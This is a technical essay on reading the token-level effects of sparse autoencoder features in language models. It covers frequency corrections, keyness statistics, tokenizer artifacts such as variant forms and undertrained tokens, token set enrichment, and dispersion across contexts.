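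Shu and colleagues warn that the plain readout may fail for this reason with frequent words whose vectors are long. But it's not clear that frequent words have long vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies that found shorter embeddings for frequent tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) measured OLMo-1B early in its training and found that the length of the output vectors rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most frequent tokens. Plotting length against frequency takes minutes, so it makes more sense to check the model being studied than to rely on either pattern.

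The direction of the rows is also related to token frequency. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that one bias parameter just before the output of BERT and GPT-2 makes frequent words more likely and rare words less likely, and that one direction in the output embeddings encodes word frequency. A feature whose decoder direction points partly along this direction will raise the scores of " the" and the comma in its readout, regardless of its other effects.

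In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that carry frequent tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits the unembedding matrix into perpendicular directions and orders them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. They constructed an activation vector for an "average" token, with logits as close as possible to the logarithms of token frequencies in a public corpus. Then they removed one direction at a time and recorded how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The changes were largest for the directions that the matrix amplifies most and least. Removing those directions changed the logits of rare and randomly chosen tokens much less.

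Removing both ends changes the logit lens's top tokens. Wu, Chen and colleagues applied the lens to Llama's vector for a paragraph about the logit lens itself. Before filtering, the top six tokens were " the", a comma, " a", a quotation mark, " in" and " that". After filtering, they were " activations", " neur", "ambre", " viewpoints", " representations" and "sole". The filtered list is clearly better, although two of its tokens look like noise.

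The same filter may not suit every feature's readout. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested vectors that represent whole texts, and an SAE feature's direction may contain much less of the "average" token. The readout is also a sum over singular directions, each weighted by its singular value (the amount of amplification), so filtering out the least amplified directions will hardly change the list for an ordinary feature. For a feature that lies mostly along those directions, the filter could remove part of its real effect. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) claims in its title that these directions are important.

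In early layers, the plain logit lens has the opposite problem and gives frequent tokens too little probability. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compared it with the tuned lens. The tuned lens applies a linear map and a constant offset before the unembedding, both trained to bring each layer's prediction close to the model's final one. With the tuned lens, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the plain lens, most top predictions in early layers were tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent.

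Gupta and colleagues argue that the tuned lens is right and that early layers contain predictions based on token frequency. They trained a tuned lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its normal weight, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is good evidence against the plain lens. It is weaker evidence about features, because the tuned lens adds the same offset whatever the activations are, and the offset alone could produce many of the frequent tokens. The offset cancels when we compare readouts with and without a feature (leaving normalization aside). So a readout from an early layer is unreliable for frequent tokens, but we can't conclude that early features typically promote " the".

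### Features for single words are mostly about mid-frequency words

Some features are active on just one word and its variants, and these single-token features tend to have the cleanest token lists. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 364 of them in SAEs for GPT-2 small, 331 in the first layer. For 89% of single-token features, the word that activates the feature most is also the top token of its logit readout, compared with 12% for other features.

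The words themselves are mostly of middling frequency. This is how the first-layer features divide up by the frequency rank of their word:

| Frequency rank | Single-token features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that mid-frequency words are common enough to get their own features, while the model handles very common words through context and represents rare words with shared features. That may be right, but their definition of a single-token feature probably contributes to the pattern. It requires the feature to be about a complete word with a space before it, and many rare tokens are fragments. The other features didn't have to meet this condition.

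The result suggests that single-token features, whose correct answers are known, are an incomplete test of a keyness statistic. Most of their words are neither rare enough nor common enough to cause much trouble, so a statistic could do well on "Manhattan" and "triangle" and still fail on a feature for commas or a rare script.

### What each correction costs

Nobody seems to have compared the possible corrections on SAE features, but their costs follow from the arithmetic.

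The simplest correction is to drop all tokens below a minimum probability and rank the rest by log ratio. The minimum should apply to the higher of $p_v$ and $q_v$. If it applied only to $q_v$, it would remove a token that the feature raised from one in a million to 1%, which may be the most interesting token. The main drawback is that the ranking can depend on the exact minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, " icicle" just passes and ranks first, but with 0.002 it is dropped and " ice" ranks first. A minimum can also leave a feature for Telugu text with an empty list if the contexts are in English and no Telugu token becomes likely.

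Smoothing with Kilgarriff's constant $k$ works more gradually, but it can hide an effect that is spread over many rare tokens. Suppose a feature raises the probability of each of 200 Telugu fragments from 0.0000001 to 0.00001. With $k = 0.0001$, each fragment has a smoothed ratio of only 1.1 and would rank below " the". The fragments' combined probability rises from 0.00002 to 0.002, which gives a smoothed ratio of 17.5. Adding up the probabilities of related tokens before smoothing therefore avoids the problem, if one knows which tokens belong together.

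A prior replaces the constant with an amount that depends on the token. If $\pi_v$ is the token's probability in text generally and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the prior, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{p_v + \kappa\,\pi_v}{q_v + \kappa\,\pi_v}$$

This doesn't reduce the scores of rare tokens. If a token is about as likely in the context as it is in general, then $\pi_v \approx q_v$, and the ratio simplifies to $(p_v/q_v + \kappa)/(1 + \kappa)$. This depends on the token only through $p_v/q_v$, so the ranking is the same as by log ratio. With $\kappa = 0.1$, "zzle" still scores 48.

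The prior does reduce the scores of common tokens that are out of place. Suppose " court" has a general probability of 0.0002, and in a recipe the feature raises it from 0.0000001 to 0.000001. The plain ratio is 10, but with the prior it is 1.04. This is useful when averaging over contexts, because such tokens can otherwise contribute large ratios even when the change in their probability hardly affects the text.

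A prior also needs good estimates of token frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) counts tokens in text from the Pile using each model's tokenizer, and keeps only the most frequent part of the vocabulary because the counts for the rest are poor. So the prior is least reliable for rare tokens, some of which hardly occurred in training. The model's average prediction over many contexts might be a better source, since it gives every token a probability above zero.

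Another approach is to compare each token only with tokens of similar frequency. One could sort the vocabulary into frequency bands and measure how many standard deviations each token's score is from its band's mean. Then " the" is compared with " of" and " and", and "zzle" with other rare fragments. Gupta and colleagues use bands for the 10 most frequent tokens, the next 90, the next 900 and the rest, but bands of such different sizes would distort this comparison. No value in a group of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, while in a band of 49,000 tokens chance alone typically produces a value more than four standard deviations out. Comparing each token with, say, the 500 nearest to it in frequency would be fairer.

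This comparison removes any effect that all tokens of similar frequency share. If a feature mainly makes common words more likely, every common word rises by a similar amount and none stands out from the others in its band. The average change in each band is therefore worth reporting next to the list.

The last correction looks across features and asks whether a token scores higher for this feature than it usually does. For the logit readout, it takes a single subtraction. Averaging a token's scores over all $C$ features in the dictionary gives

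$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_j w_v \cdot d_j = w_v \cdot \bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the average decoder direction. Subtracting each token's average score is thus the same as computing the readout for $d_i - \bar d$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the token's scores over the features also corrects for long rows.

The corrected score measures how a feature's effect on a token differs from the average effect across features. If a token scores −0.02 for this feature and −0.10 on average, its corrected score is +0.08, and it may appear on the list of promoted tokens even though the feature doesn't raise it. The corrected score also depends on which other features are in the dictionary. If an SAE had fifty features that promote commas, they would raise the comma's average score and so lower its corrected score for each of them.

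Sometimes the average itself is informative. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) studied "hubs", tokens whose unembedding vectors are close to the model's final vectors in many contexts. It found that these were frequent tokens that were sensible candidates for the next token, and that which ones appeared depended on the context. In other kinds of data, hubs are often a nuisance that researchers try to remove. If many features raise the comma because commas are often a good guess, subtracting the average removes a real part of the model's behaviour. That may be fine when describing a feature's topic, but it distorts measurements of the feature's effect on predictions.

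### The mutual-information objective

Wu, Yuan and colleagues use a score that includes a correction across features. They draw words from a fixed vocabulary instead of using passages, so a repeated phrase cannot fill the list. They then look for the set of $M$ words whose mutual information with a feature is highest, which is the set that most reduces uncertainty about what the feature encodes. To make this computable, they assume that the feature's direction is the only vector that expresses its content.

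The calculation starts from the ordinary readout scores $r_{v,i} = w_v \cdot d_i$ for every word $v$ and feature $i$, and has three steps:

1. Turn the feature's scores into proportions over the words: $P(v \mid i) = e^{r_{v,i}} / \sum_u e^{r_{u,i}}$.
2. Turn the word's scores into proportions over the features: $P(i \mid v) = e^{r_{v,i}} / \sum_j e^{r_{v,j}}$.
3. Choose the $M$ words that maximize the sum of $P(v \mid i)\,\log P(i \mid v)$.

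The second step contains the correction. A word that scores high for every feature has a small $P(i \mid v)$ for each of them. In logarithms, the step subtracts a separate amount from each word's score:

$$\ln P(i \mid v) = r_{v,i} - \ln \sum_j e^{r_{v,j}}$$

If the word's scores over the features are roughly normal, with mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $s_v$, the correction subtracts about $\ln C + \mu_v + s_v^2/2$. It subtracts more from words with a high average score and from words with long rows.

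The third step has a problem, which a toy example with two features and four words makes visible. The last column uses a small change to the formula:

| Word | Score, cold feature | Score, law feature | $P(v \mid \text{cold})$ | $P(\text{cold} \mid v)$ | As printed | With $\ln C$ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.47 | 0 |
| "ice" | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.88 | −0.032 | **0.14** |
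| "judge" | 0 | 2 | 0.034 | 0.12 | −0.072 | −0.049 |
| "chair" | 0 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.50 | **−0.024** | 0 |

The plain readout for the cold feature ranks "the" first. The printed formula moves "the" to the bottom, as intended, but it ranks "chair" first, which is unrelated to either feature. This happens because the logarithm of a proportion is never positive, so no word gets a value above zero, and words with a tiny $P(v \mid i)$ rank highest because their values are closest to zero. The problem gets worse with more features. Wu, Yuan and colleagues use 65,536 features, so the logarithm is close to −11 for most words, and the formula mostly selects the words with the lowest $P(v \mid i)$.

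The derivation drops a term that would be constant only if the probabilities of the chosen words always summed to the same total. Restoring it, with all features equally likely beforehand, gives

$$P(v \mid i)\,\ln\!\big(C \cdot P(i \mid v)\big)$$

and "ice" comes first. Many of the published word lists make sense, so the software presumably does something other than the printed formula. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper should check this step.

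The repaired score is close to TF-IDF, the standard weighting in document search. TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in a document by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 documents, this logarithm is zero for a word found in all of them and $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9, for a word found in ten. Here features take the place of documents. If a word scored equally for $n$ features and had a negligible share in the rest, $P(i \mid v)$ would be $1/n$ and the logarithm would be $\ln(C/n)$. Wu, Yuan and colleagues point out the common origin of the two methods. They prefer their own derivation because TF-IDF relies on assumptions about how words are distributed over documents.

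The normalization doesn't seem to remove general-purpose words entirely. Wu, Yuan and colleagues print fewer than thirty of their ten-word lists, and "pros", "stake" and "composition" each appear in three of them, for features with labels as different as gardening, music education and energy resources.

### How many features the word lists explained

Wu, Yuan and colleagues tested the method on an SAE for layer 8 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. They compared it with TopAct, which shows the five passages that activate a feature most, and N2G, which also masks words that contribute little to the activation. GPT-4o-mini summarized each list of words or passages, then judged in a separate conversation whether they fitted the summary, on a four-point scale from "yes" to "no". An explanation counted as successful if it received one of the two answers closest to "yes".

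| Method | Features active in the validation text | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 67.39% | 66.98% |
| TopAct | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| N2G | 38.79% | 15.13% |

The gap is much wider over all features because the other two methods produce no results for a feature that is never active. TopAct's two rates imply that only about 39% of the features were active anywhere in the 12 million tokens of validation text. The first column is therefore the fairer comparison, and it shows a lead of eight percentage points over TopAct.

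By the same arithmetic, the mutual-information method must have "explained" about 67% of the features that were never active, because its two rates are so close. Some of those may well be rare features with a real meaning. But the success rate is about the same whether or not a feature is ever active, which suggests that the test mostly measures how easily GPT-4o-mini finds a theme in ten words. It labelled one list, "mirror; tap; household; Hall; interior; echo; click; themes; Roman; elements", as interior design. Scoring random lists of ten words would have shown how much of the 67% comes from this.

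The comparison also changes too many things at once to show whether the frequency correction helps. The mutual-information method shows words instead of passages, gets them from the weights instead of from activations, and uses a summary prompt with different worked examples. The tables don't include the plain logit readout, which would differ from this method only in lacking the normalization across features. The steering experiments compare the same three methods, so they omit it too. A fair baseline would take the ten words with the highest readout scores from the same vocabulary and give them to GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt. This would need no new runs of Mistral, since the readout scores are already the input to the method's first step.

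## Remove the artifacts of the tokenizer

Frequency corrections reorder the tokens but still treat each one as a separate item. The dashboard feature's top ten tokens were six forms of "dashboard" and four of "dash". This repetition is a tokenizer artifact, meaning it comes from how the tokenizer splits text rather than from what the feature does. A model with a different vocabulary could have a feature with the same effect but a quite different list.

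### What tokenizers put in the list

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " ice" and "ice" are separate tokens, and capital letters add more forms. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six forms of a word ("the", "The" and "THE", each with and without a space). They checked the 10,000 most frequent English words against cl100k, a tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4. It has single tokens for 3,784 of these words, with an average of 4.2 forms per word, and includes all six forms for 771. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, also count plurals as near duplicates, and find that near duplicates make up from 35% of the vocabulary (Llama 2) to 46% (Claude 2.1).

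Variants of the same word push other words off the list and can make it look more coherent than it is. Five forms of "ice" score high on Liu and Deng's spelling criterion, though a reader learns little more from them than from one.

Other entries are fragments of words, like "ashboard". Byte pair encoding keeps the intermediate results of its merges, so Qwen3.8's vocabulary contains "rastructure" as well as "Infrastructure". When a fragment can start many different words, the list doesn't show which of them the feature promotes.

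Some tokens hold only part of a character. Computers store most characters outside the English alphabet as two to four bytes, and a byte-level tokenizer can split those bytes across tokens. A token with an incomplete character has no printable form, so software usually shows a replacement symbol, which makes different tokens look the same. The top ten tokens for an emoji feature could all appear as this symbol, each being the first part of an emoji. To read such a token, one has to let the model continue until the character is complete.

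Translations of the same word, such as "limit" in several languages, also take up places in the top-token list. I would not merge them by default, because they may show that the feature works across languages. Merging them would also make a feature that switches the model from English to French seem to do nothing.

The last kind of artifact is the undertrained token, which is in the vocabulary but barely appeared in the model's training text. It needs a different remedy from the others.

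### Add the probabilities, then compute the score

The remedy for variants is to treat all forms of a word as one item. Schäfer and colleagues define the probability of a group of tokens $G$ as the sum of its members' probabilities. Applied to both runs, this gives

$$P_G = \sum_{v \in G} p_v \qquad\qquad Q_G = \sum_{v \in G} q_v$$

Only one token can come next, so the sum is exactly the probability that the next token is some form of the word. Any keyness statistic can use $P_G$ and $Q_G$ in place of $p_v$ and $q_v$.

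Here is an invented top ten for a feature about cold things, in order of log ratio. The middle columns show how often each token would appear in a million predictions:

| Token | Without the feature | With it | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ice" | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| " Ice" | 50 | 450 | 9 |
| "Ice" | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| " ICE" | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| " ice" | 1,000 | 7,000 | 7 |
| " frost" | 100 | 650 | 6.5 |
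| " frozen" | 500 | 3,000 | 6 |
| " snow" | 400 | 2,200 | 5.5 |
| " freezer" | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| " icy" | 100 | 450 | 4.5 |

Five forms of "ice" fill the top half of the list. Merged into one word, they go from 1,066 appearances to 7,597, so the word becomes 7.1 times as likely. It still ranks first, and the merge frees four places for other words.

The merged ratio is an average of the five ratios, weighted by how common each form was without the feature. " ice" makes up 94% of the weight. The four forms at the top of the list ranked that high because they are rare. If " ice" had a ratio of only 3 and the other ratios stayed the same, the merged ratio would be 3.4, and the word would drop from first place to below " icy".

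No ranking formula can do this merging. The log-likelihood score $G^2$ does rank rare forms lower. With $N = 10{,}000$, it gives " ice" 50.6 and " ICE" only 0.1. But if the forms of a word are about equally likely, they split its score, and the word can rank below another that has only one form. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" compete for probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that a model can give the right concept the most total probability and still answer wrong, because a single wrong string is more likely than the single right one. Holtzman and colleagues use a form of PMI to adjust each answer for how likely it was beforehand. This improved accuracy, but the method still scores each string separately.

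Adding up logit changes instead would be wrong. Apart from the shared softmax constant, a logit change is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so adding logit changes multiplies the ratios. For the five forms of "ice" this gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7.5 × 7 = 37,800, although the word became only seven times as likely. The sum also depends on the arbitrary zero of the logit scale, because adding $c$ to every logit change raises the total by $5c$ for a group of five tokens but by only $c$ for a single token. With a large enough $c$, the largest group always ranks first. Averaging the logit changes is less bad, but it gives " ICE" as much weight as " ice", which is 500 times as common.

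The logit of a group is

$$\ell_G = \ln \sum_{v \in G} e^{\ell_v}$$

and for a small direct effect it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell_G}{da_i} = \frac{\sum_{v \in G} p_v r_v}{\sum_{v \in G} p_v}$$

The group's score is the average of its members' readout scores, weighted by their current probabilities. The logit readout uses no text and so has no probabilities, but token frequencies from a corpus can serve as the weights instead. If the goal is just a more readable list, keeping only the highest-scoring form of each word may be enough.

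### When merging hides the effect

Some features change which form of a word the model predicts. Suppose a feature that makes the model start a new sentence lowers the probability of " the" from 0.02 to 0.005 and raises that of " The" from 0.005 to 0.02. Each token's probability changes by a factor of four, but the sum stays at 0.025, so every statistic for the merged word shows no effect. Grouping would therefore hide features that promote capital letters, as well as partition features that separate tokens with a leading space from tokens without one.

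The merged $G^2$ score is never higher than the sum of the members' two-cell scores, and the two are equal only if every form changes by the same factor. The difference measures how much of the effect is a choice between forms. For "ice" the separate scores add up to 55.52 and the merged score is 55.48, so merging loses almost nothing. For " the" and " The" the separate scores add up to 193 and the merged score is zero. Both scores are easy to compute, and a large gap between them is a good reason to show the unmerged list.

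Schäfer and colleagues found that models treat the forms differently. When they merged near duplicates in the training text of small models, the models did worse, about as if they had seen 5 to 10% less text. The embeddings of natural near duplicates had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.8 for artificial duplicates that were perfectly interchangeable. Much of the harm came from merging words in the text the models read, so this is only indirect evidence about merging words in a list of predictions. But their example of " he" and "he" applies directly to such a list. A program that strips spaces would group the two, although " he" is a pronoun and "he" without a space may be the end of "breathe".

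### Follow a fragment to the end of the word

Grouping fails when one form of a word is a single token and another isn't. According to Land and Meister, this is true of 5,178 words in cl100k. For example, " together" is one token, but without the space it is split into "to" and "gether". Adding the probability of "to" to the group would also include the probability of every other word that starts with "to".

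The alternative is to score whole words. To get a word's probability, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. With most current tokenizers there is one more step, because a space belongs to the following word and so the model hasn't yet shown that the word is over. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correct formula. Let $B(x)$ be the total probability, after the text $x$, of all tokens that start a new word or end the text. For a word with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ after a context $c$,

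$$P(\text{word} \mid c) = \Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\Big] \cdot \frac{B(c, s_1, \dots, s_n)}{B(c)}$$

The numerator makes sure that the word ends there. The denominator does the same for the last word of the context.

Pimentel and Meister use the example "She saw the mark", where the token " mark" could also be the start of "marker". Suppose a feature for stationery changes the probabilities like this (the numbers are invented, "er" always ends the word, and $B(c)$ is close to 1):

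| | Without the feature | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Token " mark" | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| "er" after " mark" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New word after " mark" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Word "mark" | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Word "marker" | 0.002 | 0.015 |

The word "marker" became 7.5 times as likely and the word "mark" became slightly less likely, but a token list would show that the token " mark" became 50% more likely.

Leaving out the factor $B$ counts some probability twice. Without the feature, "mark" would get 0.020 and "marker" 0.002, which add up to more than the 0.020 probability of the token " mark" that begins both words. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than one, and proposes a method that counts the space as part of the word before it. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic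 analyses with the correct formula, the measured values changed significantly but the conclusions stayed the same. The correction probably matters more for a feature's list, where fragments like " mark" can take up several of the ten places.

The correction needs no extra run of the model for an existing text, but it does for a list of candidate words, because the model has to read each fragment before it can predict the next one. Following 50 fragments by one token in 1,000 contexts, with and without the feature, takes 100,000 extra one-token steps. Following all 256,000 of Gemma 2's tokens would take over 500,000 steps for a single context. It makes sense to follow only the fragments near the top of the list, and to drop a continuation once its probability is negligible both with and without the feature. The researcher also has to decide whether the feature keeps acting while the model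 completes the word. In an amplification experiment it probably should, since otherwise the later tokens only show the effect that carries over from the first position.

Some evidence suggests that the word is a natural unit for the model too. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B stores as single tokens into two pieces and fed them to the model. Attention in an early layer passes information from the first piece to the second, and the rest of that layer combines the two into something like the whole word's usual activations. Near the end of the model, they measured how similar the activations were to those of the whole word. The model's top prediction was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of words with the highest similarity, and 24% of the time in the fifth with the lowest. "ad" plus "vanced" worked, but after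 "advance" plus "d" the model predicted "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word. However, these experiments test how a model reads words, and it might not plan a whole word when it predicts the first piece.

### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

Developers often train the tokenizer on different text from the model, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever appear in the model's own training data. In the tokenizer of the code model StarCoder2, several long tokens come from a single document with a very long variable name. To find such tokens, Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use the embeddings to pick out the 2% of tokens that look least trained, then prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as undertrained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. They found 67 undertrained tokens in GPT-2 XL, including "InstoreAndOnline", and 3,161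 in Gemma 2B. Such tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. For OLMo, a model with public training data, their measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in that data.

Other tests produce much higher figures, but they measure different things. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) flags 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's. A token fails its test if the model can't repeat it, can't spell it or can't count its characters, and a model may well miscount the letters of a word it uses correctly.

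*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require running the model. It splits the unembedding matrix into its singular directions and adds up the sizes of each token's components along them, which in effect measures the length of the token's row. Tokens more than two standard deviations below the mean are candidates. They make up 2.17% of the vocabulary for Gemma-2-2B and 4.88% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. About 2.3% of any normal distribution is that far below the mean, so the figure for Gemma mostly reflects the choice of cutoff.

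Undertrained tokens can fill a logit readout all at once. Training lowers the score of every token that isn't the right answer, and a token that is never the right answer only ever gets pushed down. Land and Bartolo therefore expect the unembedding rows of undertrained tokens to point in a similar direction, and their method relies on this. Write such a row as a shared vector $u$ plus a small remainder $\varepsilon_v$. Its readout score is then

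$$r_v = u \cdot d_i + \varepsilon_v \cdot d_i$$

If $u \cdot d_i$ is high, hundreds of undertrained tokens get high scores, and their small remainders determine which ten make the list. The reader would see strings like "InstoreAndOnline" and look for a theme. A row close to zero can also top the list. Its score is close to zero for any feature, which is enough if nearly all other scores are negative.

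A tight cluster of tokens can also be a sign of undertraining, because undertrained tokens form tight clusters. The most tightly clustered direction that Miyashita found in Gemma-2-2B consists of old spellings with the long s, such as "itſelf". Miyashita takes this as a sign that Google trained the model on many old books, but it could just as easily mean that the model saw very little of this spelling. Land and Bartolo found many tokens with the long s among the undertrained ones in the first Gemma models.

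When there are two runs to compare, the log ratio and PMI can put undertrained tokens first, while smoothing, $G^2$ and Delta P push them down the list, as they did with "zzle". In an English context, these three also push down most translations, which are unlikely there. They don't help with fragments or partial characters, which can be very likely tokens.

The logit readout has no probabilities to smooth, so the practical solution is to remove known undertrained tokens before sorting. The number that would have ranked near the top is worth recording, because a large number suggests that the feature's direction has a component along $u$.

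Undertrained tokens can also look alarming. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted. Most of the polluted tokens come from online gambling or adult content. Miyashita found a similar group of Chinese lottery strings among the shortest rows in GPT-OSS-120B. If one of these tokens tops a feature's list, it may be there because of the tokenizer's training text, so it is poor evidence that the feature is about gambling.

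### Test whole sets of tokens

Merging variants shortens a list, but ten words may still be too few to show that a feature promotes a class of several thousand tokens. Token set enrichment analysis tests such a class directly. The researchers who sorted GPT-2 small's layer-8 features by the shape of their scores in 2024 borrowed it from biology, where it shows whether a known group of genes is unusually active in, say, patients with diabetes. It works like this:

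1. Rank the whole vocabulary by the feature's readout scores.
2. Choose a set of tokens, such as all tokens in capital letters.
3. Go down the ranking with a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it.
4. Take the sum's furthest distance from zero as the enrichment score.
5. Repeat this for every set in a library of sets, and for every feature.

In the simplest version, the upward steps total 1 and the downward steps total −1, so the sum ends at zero. For example, with a vocabulary of ten tokens and a set of three, each token in the set adds 1/3 and each of the others subtracts 1/7. If the set's tokens are in places 1, 2 and 4, the sum climbs to 0.86. If they are in places 2, 6 and 9, it stays within 0.24 of zero.

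The library included 33,135 tokens that start with a space, 2,775 tokens in capitals and 1,691 made up of digits. It also included sets of common first names and sets of verb forms identified by an automatic part-of-speech tagger. The researchers ran the test on the 5,000 features with the most skewed scores.

Feature 89's top ten tokens suggested only two-letter capitals, but on Neuronpedia the feature also seemed to improve the model's predictions before longer capitalized tokens, which supports the broader description from the enrichment test. Feature 5382 had the highest score, for verbs ending in "-ing". The low-scoring tokens in that set were " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had wrongly labelled as verbs, so their low scores reflect errors in the set, not in the feature.

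Feature 18006 scored high for both past-tense verbs and past participles. Most English verbs use the same form for both, so the two sets share many tokens and the scores can't distinguish them. Comparing "began" with "begun" and "saw" with "seen" might have resolved the ambiguity, but the researchers didn't pursue this.

The method finds only classes that are in the library. The tags are noisy because the tagger is designed for words in sentences, not single tokens. The scores come from the readout, so they cover only direct effects. An enriched set may also describe the words that a feature responds to rather than the ones it promotes, because GPT-2 uses tied embeddings and *Tokenized SAEs* estimates that 35 to 45% of the features in this family of SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

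Every token in a set also counts equally, however unlikely it is. A feature can be enriched for capitals because it raises two thousand tokens that the model would almost never produce. Adding up the set's probabilities in both runs, as for the forms of a word, shows how much more often the model would produce any member of the set.

The researchers set no significance threshold and labelled the three highest-scoring features for each set. Setting one by comparing each set with random sets of the same size would make almost any real set look significant, because related tokens have related scores and six forms of one word would count as six successes. It would be better to compare the set's score for one feature with its scores for all the other features, or for random directions. This would also account for some of their sets scoring higher than others across features in general.

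## Check that the effect holds across contexts

The scores in a list of tokens, words or whole sets are usually averages over contexts, so two features with very different effects can have the same score.

### Two features with the same average

Suppose a researcher tests two features on ten documents, with 100 contexts from each. Without either feature, the probability of " ice" is 0.001 in every context. The first feature is steady and raises it to 0.003 in every context. The second is patchy and raises it to 0.021 throughout one document, such as a freezer manual, but leaves it unchanged in the other nine.

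| | Steady feature | Patchy feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability without the feature | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average probability with the feature | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Log ratio of the averages | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Average of the log ratios | 1.58 | 0.44 |
| Dispersion (DP) | 0 | 0.9 |

Delta P, $G^2$ and every other statistic computed from the average probabilities will give the two features the same score. Averaging the log ratios separates them, but a feature that made " ice" 36% more likely in every context would also score 0.44.

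The last row measures dispersion, which is how evenly an effect or a word is spread. DP, short for "deviation of proportions", compares each part's share of the corpus with its share of the word's occurrences, as Gries (2021), in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, explains. For a feature, let $s_j$ be document $j$'s share of the contexts and $e_j$ its share of the total rise in the token's probability:

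$$DP = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |e_j - s_j|$$

With the steady feature, each document has a tenth of the contexts and a tenth of the rise, so DP is 0. With the patchy feature, one document has a tenth of the contexts and all of the rise. That gives ½ × (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.9, the highest possible value for ten equal documents. (If a feature raises the token in some documents and lowers it in others, the rises and the falls need separate calculations.)

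The rise can also be uneven because the token's starting probability differs between documents. Suppose " ice" starts at 0.01 in the freezer manual and 0.0001 in each of the other nine documents, and a feature triples it in all ten. The manual then has 92% of the rise, and DP is 0.82. Setting $s_j$ to the document's share of the token's total probability without the feature brings DP to 0.

### Count the documents

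Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, count how many texts in each corpus contain a word at least once and use those counts instead of word frequencies in the log-likelihood formula. In their tests on online travel blogs, this gave better keywords than four other methods.

For predictions, "at least once" needs a probability threshold, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability in every document. With a threshold of 0.002, " ice" is present in none of the ten documents without a feature, in all ten with the steady feature, and in one with the patchy feature. The log-likelihood scores are 27.7 for the steady feature and 1.4 for the patchy one.

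Gries objects that a yes-or-no count discards too much. In one of his examples, a word occurs six times in a corpus of 31,000 words, in three of its ten parts. It makes no difference to the count whether the word occurs twice in each of the three largest parts or four times in one tiny part and once in each of two others. DP is 0.52 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. (Gries prints 0.81, which doesn't match the part sizes in his table.)

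He also argues that dispersion can't substitute for frequency. In the spoken part of the British National Corpus, the two are closely related overall, but mostly because of very common and very rare words. Among words that occur about 2,000 to 6,000 times, such as "council" and "nothing", frequency explains only 9% of the variation in DP. Useful keywords tend to come from this middle range.

In *Not just frequency*, Gries therefore adds a third score, dispersion, to frequency and association. It measures how much more evenly a word is spread in the target corpus than in the reference corpus. He offers formulas for combining the three, such as dispersion + association × frequency, but prefers to look at them separately, because a combined score can hide differences between words. In his earlier paper, multiplying frequency by evenness gives "pull" and "chairman" almost the same score (375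 and 368), although "chairman" is far more frequent and "pull" far more evenly spread.

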